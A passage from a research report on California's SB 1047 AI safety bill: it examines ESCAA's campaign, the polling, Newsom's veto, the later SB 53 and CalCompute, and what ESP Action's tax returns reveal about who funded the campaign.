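Other critics objected to regulating by size at all. CalChamber wanted rules for high-risk uses of AI rather than for the technology itself. The Assembly committee conceded that a model below the threshold might one day prove dangerous and models above it harmless. Its remedy was to let a state body revise the computing threshold from 2027. The $100 million figure would have changed only with inflation, so the law would not have covered a dangerous model that cost less than that to train until the legislature acted.

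The bill also faced an antimonopoly objection. The Chamber of Progress warned that special rules for the largest models would discourage new ones and entrench the leading companies. The Chamber spoke for the industry, so there is reason to doubt its concern for newcomers, but the point is serious, and ESCAA was the co-sponsor best placed to answer it. In April ESCAA had a decent answer, since the bill's provisions for open pricing and public computing would both help newcomers. By August the bill no longer included the pricing provision and called only for a report on public computing.

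ESCAA's public replies rarely went into this kind of detail. Olle said in August that the guardrails would "not hamper progress", but her statements did not address open models, fine-tuning or the choice of size as the test. Otherwise she concentrated on the critics' motives. Attacking Big Tech was a fair response to companies that wanted no binding rules, but it did not apply to every opponent. CalChamber (2024) included AI researchers from seven University of California campuses, Stanford and the University of Southern California among the opponents.

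### The YouGov poll

While the bill was on Newsom's desk, Economic Security Project Action released *New YouGov National Poll Shows 80% Support for SB 1047* (2024). The 80% figure comes from YouGov's *Registered Voter Omnibus* (2024), an online survey of 1,136 registered voters conducted between 11 and 13 September, with a margin of error of 3.1 points.

The survey first described the bill and asked whether people supported it. In all, 78 percent did (54 percent strongly and 24 percent somewhat), 12 percent opposed it and 10 percent were not sure. The survey then asked people to choose whether Newsom should sign the bill or reject it, and 80 percent chose "sign it". This was a forced choice, and the results show no "not sure" answers. If everyone who took a side on the first question kept to it on the second, about a fifth of the undecided respondents chose signing and the rest chose rejecting.

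The wording of the first question matters more than those two points. It described the bill as requiring safety tests on the most powerful AI systems. If the tests showed that a system could help someone shut down the power grid or create biological weapons, the company would have to add "reasonable safeguards". This is a fair summary of the main duties, but it includes no opposing arguments and doesn't mention start-ups or open models. It also leaves out CalCompute, so the poll cannot show whether voters wanted the part of the bill that ESCAA had announced first.

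Other polls show how much the wording counted:

- *California Likely Voter Survey*, which also tested a description of the proposal, found 77 percent in favour.
- AIPI's *SB 1047 Survey* (2024), from a policy group that favours regulation, gave both sides' arguments, including the worry about small and open-source developers. Support was 59 percent, with 20 percent opposed.
- AIPI's *2.5x More Voters Support SB1047 than Oppose it in Collaborative Poll* used questions that the group had written with an economist who opposed the bill. Just over six in ten Californian voters were in favour.
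- Bold Decision (2024) asked 1,005 likely Californian voters which level of government should handle AI safety. Washington beat Sacramento by 51 percent to 25.

Hearing opposing arguments seems to have lowered support for the bill by nearly 20 points, but the bill kept a large lead. The Bold Decision result does not contradict this, because someone can prefer a federal law and still want a state law while Congress does nothing. About 60 percent is the safest estimate of informed support in California, and ESCAA could have used that number to make its case.

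### The veto

Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. According to California Compute, a coalition that campaigns for the cluster, one of his main objections was that rules focused on the largest models could give the public a "false sense of security". He agreed that the state could not wait for a catastrophe before acting. Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024) reported that he would work on new guardrails with Fei-Fei Li of Stanford and other experts. As part of the case for CalCompute, the Senate committee had quoted Li's complaint that public-sector researchers were falling far behind industry in resources.

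In Economic Security California Action's *Veto of Popular AI Safety Legislation Ignores Overwhelming Public Support* (2024), Olle blamed the veto on the influence of a "deep pocketed tech industry". That may be partly right, since the industry had lobbied hard, but the problem with size thresholds was also real, and the Assembly's analysts had described it in June. In his office's *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, Wiener complained that Newsom should have raised his concerns while there was still time to change the text.

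The legislature could have overridden the veto with a two-thirds vote in each house, a step that the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024) called unusual. An override needed 54 votes in the 80-seat Assembly, six more than the bill had received.

### SB 53 and CalCompute today

Wiener tried again in 2025 with SB 53, and ESCAA co-sponsored that bill too. The California Legislature's *Artificial intelligence models* (2025), an analysis for the final Senate vote, lists ESCAA, Encode and the Secure AI Project as co-sponsors, but not the Center for AI Safety Action Fund. CalMatters' *Economic Security Project Action* records the group's testimony on SB 53 in March and September. The Assembly passed the bill by 45 votes to 7, and Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after he vetoed SB 1047.

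The new law relies on disclosure. Large developers must publish their safety frameworks, issue transparency reports and tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about critical safety incidents. The law kept whistleblower protections, although late amendments excluded contractors. SB 53 dropped SB 1047's ban on releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk, its shutdown requirement and its yearly outside audits. Legislators also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, a tenth of what SB 1047 would have allowed for a first violation involving the cheapest model it covered. Anthropic, which the law regulates, supported it.

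The CalCompute provision in the enacted text, which CounselStack reproduces, is almost unchanged from the final version of SB 1047. It again calls for a consortium to develop a framework, gives preference to the University of California as the cluster's home, and depends on an appropriation. The report is due by 1 January 2027, a year later than under SB 1047.

SB 53 committed the state only to studying an investment in computing power for public AI, but Economic Security California Action described this as much more than a plan. Its *California Assembly Passes SB 53* (2025) claimed that CalCompute would "disrupt concentration" in infrastructure held by Amazon, Microsoft and Google. When Newsom signed the bill, Olle said in a statement published by Economic Security Project that the state now had "an investment in the computing power" for public AI.

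That study is now under way. StateScoop's *California researchers are mapping public AI resources* (2026) reported on 1 December that the consortium was preparing a statewide assessment of computing resources and workforce needs. The legislature has presumably funded at least the planning, since the provision could not take effect otherwise, but there is no sign yet of money to build the cluster. California Compute's *Coalition Research* lists research on the cost to the state, funding sources and the rules for choosing users as still in progress.

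Some California colleges are going ahead without CalCompute. Echelman (2026), in *Why California’s universities are setting up their own AI data centers*, reported in November that they were setting up their own data centres and designing alternatives to ChatGPT. The University of California and the community colleges were discussing how to expand these efforts while still working with commercial providers. CalCompute could connect and expand the campus projects, which would be cheaper than starting from nothing, but legislators would still have to fund it.

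## Who paid for the campaign, and was it Hughes?

The public cannot tell who paid for ESCAA's work on SB 1047. ESCAA is part of ESP Action, the lobbying arm, which spent $3.6 million in total in 2024 and does not name its donors. Hughes chairs ESP Action and may have given it money, but no available record shows that he did. We can still set rough limits on what the campaign cost, and on how much of ESP's income came from him, using Forms 990, the yearly returns that US tax-exempt organisations must make public.

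### Who controls the money

ESP Action, the lobbying arm, dates from 2018. ESP, the charity, became a corporation only on 5 November 2020, after operating for four years through the Hopewell Fund. In its 2024 *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax*, ESP says it controls ESP Action. All five of ESP's directors sit on ESP Action's seven-member board, and the two organisations share their staff. ESP lists no other related organisation, so ESCAA is probably part of ESP Action, with no return of its own.

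ESP Action is a separate organization, although some descriptions call it a project of the Sixteen Thirty Fund, a Washington group that houses progressive campaigns inside its own corporation. ProPublica's *Economic Security Project Action Inc* shows that ESP Action has filed its own tax return for every year since 2018, which a sponsored project would not do. The mistake may come from Hopewell, which had the same managers as Sixteen Thirty. Sixteen Thirty could still have given ESP Action a grant as an outside donor.

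Hughes has been an officer of ESP Action from the start, first as secretary and treasurer and since 2023 as chair. ESP Action has never paid him, and the returns list his work as one hour a week for each organisation. Its directors approve its annual budget, so Hughes had one of seven votes on the spending for the SB 1047 campaign, regardless of who donated the money.

### Was 2024 an unusual year?

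ESP Action's revenue rose by 85 percent in the year of SB 1047, and its spending more than doubled. Its figures from earlier years, together with ESP's revenue from ProPublica's *Economic Security Project Inc*, weaken the case that the AI bill attracted new money.

| Year | ESP Action revenue | ESP Action spending | ESP revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | $1,017,591 | $88,944 | none |
| 2019 | $3,761,485 | $1,356,897 | none |
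| 2020 | $864,954 | $2,290,426 | $862,000 (from November) |
| 2021 | $4,464,780 | $3,938,081 | $9,565,463 |
| 2022 | $2,901,137 | $2,448,662 | $11,070,536 |
| 2023 | $2,485,007 | $1,696,189 | $11,162,541 |
| 2024 | $4,599,042 | $3,608,308 | $14,612,906 |

In 2021, three years before there was an AI bill to campaign for, ESP Action took in almost as much as it did in 2024 and spent about $330,000 more. Its income varies a lot from year to year, and 2023 was a low point, so almost any normal year would have looked like a surge by comparison.

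Some of the 2024 revenue had also not arrived by the end of the year. ESP Action counts a gift when the donor promises it, and unpaid promises grew from $32,226 to $1 million during the year, an increase equal to 46 percent of the rise in revenue. Money still unpaid on 31 December cannot have covered the bills of a campaign that ended with the veto in September, though a firm promise may have made the group more willing to spend.

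Grants to other organisations rose from $290,000 to $984,979, which accounts for more than a third of the increase in spending. None of the recipients that ESP Action named is based in California.

### What ESP Action spent on the bill

ESP Action wrote in its 2024 return, which the nonprofit data site Siviq reproduces, that ESCAA had led "the leading public campaign around AI legislation". It described the campaign under a programme called "Campaigns" but gave no separate cost for it. The programme cost $1,817,466 and also covered the group's work on tax credits in Washington and the states.

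The programme total includes $497,700 in grants, exactly the amount ESP Action gave to eleven outside groups. The New York Immigration Coalition received the most, $90,000, and several of the others are state budget and policy centres, including ones in Pennsylvania and Massachusetts. Subtracting the grants leaves about $1.32 million for the AI bill and the tax-credit campaigns together, and ESCAA's work could have cost a large or small part of that. Some of ESCAA's costs may also fall outside the programme total, since ESP Action separately reported spending $590,425 on its expansion in California and Illinois.

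The individual items are more specific, though most of them are no easier to assign.

| ESP Action spending, 2024 | Amount | Connection to SB 1047 |
|---|---|---|
| Fees to outside lobbyists | $40,000 | Possible, but may cover other bills |
| Advertising | $134,847 | Possible, but may cover other campaigns |
| Public affairs contract, New Orleans firm | $240,000 | Unknown |
| Event and catering, Chicago | $122,898 | Unlikely |
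| Grant to ESP | $482,279 | None shown |
| Grants to eleven other groups | $497,700 | None shown |
| Federal election spending | $107,746 | None |

If all the lobbying fees and advertising went to SB 1047, the total would be $174,847, less than 5 percent of what ESP Action spent that year. Staff time probably cost more than either. The lobbying figure covers only payments to outside firms, and ESP Action's salary total of $1,456,293 is not broken down by subject. ESP, the charity, also paid polling consultants $191,175 but did not report what the polls covered.

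The election spending is the only item that clearly was not part of the SB 1047 campaign. ProPublica's *Economic Security Project Action Inc*, a page on the 2024 federal election cycle, lists it based on a notice the group filed on 4 October, five days after the veto. It was an independent expenditure, meaning money spent for or against a federal candidate without coordinating with a candidate's campaign. On its tax return, however, ESP Action answered "no" when asked whether it had engaged in political campaign activity. There may be an explanation, but neither document gives one.

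### The California director's salary

The two organisations share staff and each reports what it paid them, so Olle's pay may show a shift towards lobbying. In 2023 ESP Action paid $59,753 of her $149,383, or 40 percent. According to its return for 2024, it paid $107,602 of her $179,336 that year, or 60 percent. Its share of the pay of Anna Aurilio, who has run the federal campaigns, was 40 percent in both years. So the California director apparently moved towards the lobbying arm in the year of SB 1047, while her federal counterpart did not.

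That is what one would expect if the bill had taken up a lot of Olle's time. But Economic Security Project reported the opposite split for the same year, with the charity paying $107,602 and ESP Action paying $71,734, or 40 percent. The two returns match for every other employee they both list. One of them must be wrong about Olle, and nothing in either shows which.

Even if the 60 percent figure is right, it is weak evidence about the bill. ESP Action's share of pay also rose from 40 to 55 percent for Adam Ruben, who runs campaigns and political strategy, so the group may simply have campaigned more in an election year. ESP Action had already paid about three-quarters of Olle's salary in 2021. She also works on cash policies and corporate power in California, so the salary split cannot show how much of her work was on AI. The sum is small too, since 20 percent of her 2024 pay is about $36,000.

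Both returns list Olle as working 36 hours a week for ESP and four for ESP Action, which fits neither version of her pay. They list the same hours for every other senior employee, so the figures probably come from a formula rather than a record of time worked.

### State lobbying reports

California makes organisations that lobby its government report their spending every quarter. These reports should be the best place to compare the two sides, but they are seriously limited because a group reports its total spending and the bills it lobbied on, but not how much it spent on each bill.

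California Target Book, a political reference service, warns that the filings identify bills only by number and that legislators reuse the numbers, so a filing that lists SB 1047 may refer to a different bill. It shows a report from TechEquity, a Bay Area nonprofit that wants more regulation of the tech industry, which lists SB 1047 with at least 19 other bills. The report covers January to March 2025, months after Newsom had vetoed SB 1047.

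None of the sources consulted gives 2023–24 lobbying totals for ESCAA, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund or Encode Justice. CalMatters links the group to half a dozen names in state records, which makes a full total harder to compile. Its database shows no campaign donations, gifts or travel payments from any of them. The closest available figure is the $40,000 that ESP Action paid to outside lobbyists nationwide.

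The opponents' totals are much larger, but they are no more specific to the bill:

- The California Chamber of Commerce spent just under $1.2 million in the first quarter of 2024, according to KQED. That covered more than 100 bills and several state agencies. In three months the Chamber spent a third of what ESP Action spent on all its work in a year.
- Google paid $7 million to the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, according to a CalMatters analysis that LAist published. Both had to report the money, so adding their totals together can count it twice. The analysis does not connect the payment to SB 1047.
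- All organisations together spent a record $545 million lobbying California's government in 2024, with technology among the leading sectors, as Bloomberg Government's *Energy, Tech Led Lobbying Spending of $545 Million in California* (2025) reported.

The opponents also outnumbered supporters by more than three to one, according to a Senate tally cited by Pluribus News. The tally does not measure money, since a small trade association counts the same as Google, but the opponents could almost certainly have outspent ESCAA many times over if they had wanted to. How much either side spent on this bill is unknown.

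### Why the returns cannot show Hughes's gifts

Both organisations attach a schedule of contributors to their returns, but the public copies have the word "restricted" in place of the donors' names, addresses and amounts. These copies therefore don't show whether Hughes was a donor.

ESP left blank another line on the charity's form that would have shown how far it depended on big donors, though without naming them. The line is for the combined amount that large donors each gave above 2 percent of the organisation's support over five years, a threshold of about $944,000 per donor for ESP. ESP probably left it blank because organisations in their first five years are exempt from the calculation, and 2024 was ESP's fifth.

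Economic Security Project's return reports $13,992,198 in contributions for 2024, excluding money from ESP Action. The group's published list of supporters shows that Hughes and Eldridge gave at least $1 million and the other donors gave at least about $6.8 million. If the list and the return count gifts in the same way, the couple gave no more than about $7.2 million, so their share of the charity's contributions that year was between 7 percent and just over half.

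That money went to the charity, ESP, which reported spending $188 on lobbying in 2024. The law would have allowed it to spend $657,872. ESP made no grant to ESP Action, the lobbying arm, but received one from it. ESP recorded that grant as $477,279, which is $5,000 less than ESP Action recorded.

However, at the end of 2024 ESP Action owed $754,681 to a related organisation, presumably ESP. Part of this may be the grant, if ESP Action had promised it but not yet paid it. If the rest was for shared staff, the charity was in effect advancing some of the lobbying arm's wages.

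To have paid for the SB 1047 campaign directly, then, Hughes would have had to give to ESP Action itself, and it is possible that he did. ESP Action received ten gifts of publicly traded shares in 2024, worth a total of $229,891, and wealthy people often give in that form. But many people own shares, and these gifts made up only about 5 percent of its contributions.

### Foundations and AI safety funders

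ESP's institutional funders, which include Ford, Hewlett, the Ballmer Group and the Robert Wood Johnson Foundation, are easier to identify. A private foundation pays a penalty tax if it earmarks a grant for lobbying, so grants like these are unlikely to have paid for work on a bill. They could have supported it indirectly, by paying for research or for the part of a salary that the charity covers. ESP reported holding a series of conversations with experts on AI in 2024, work that a foundation can fund freely.

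These four mostly work on poverty, health and economic policy, which fits with ESP coming to the bill through its interest in monopoly and public options. None specialises in AI safety, but that does not rule out an AI safety donor. Such a donor would have had good reason to support a co-sponsor that argued for the same bill on different grounds, and could have given to ESP Action without anyone outside the group finding out.

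### Does the secrecy matter?

The case against undisclosed donors is that people should be able to find out who is paying for an argument about a law. This has some force in ESCAA's case because Olle had publicly attacked the technology companies' spending on lobbying. She could do so because everyone knew who the companies were and what they stood to lose, but nobody could examine ESCAA's backers in the same way. Voters and legislators had no way to know whether a donor had investments that would gain from public computing or from rules on the largest developers, though there is no evidence that any donor did.

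ESP Action's defenders can reply that it followed the law, which also protects the anonymity of donors to groups on every side. A donor can have an honest reason to stay anonymous, such as working for a technology company that opposes a bill they support. The opponents' spending wasn't fully public either. A company can pay a trade association to lobby for it, and the public can't see how much of the payment went to a particular bill.

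The reply that the other side spent more is weaker. It is a good answer to a complaint that ESCAA bought an unfair advantage, which is hard to believe of a group with $40,000 for outside lobbyists, but it doesn't answer the complaint about disclosure, because a small campaign can also have a donor with a stake in the outcome.

ESP already publishes a list of its supporters grouped by donation size, which the law does not require. If it published a similar list for ESP Action, its lobbying arm, the list would show whether Hughes was a major donor without revealing exactly how much he gave.
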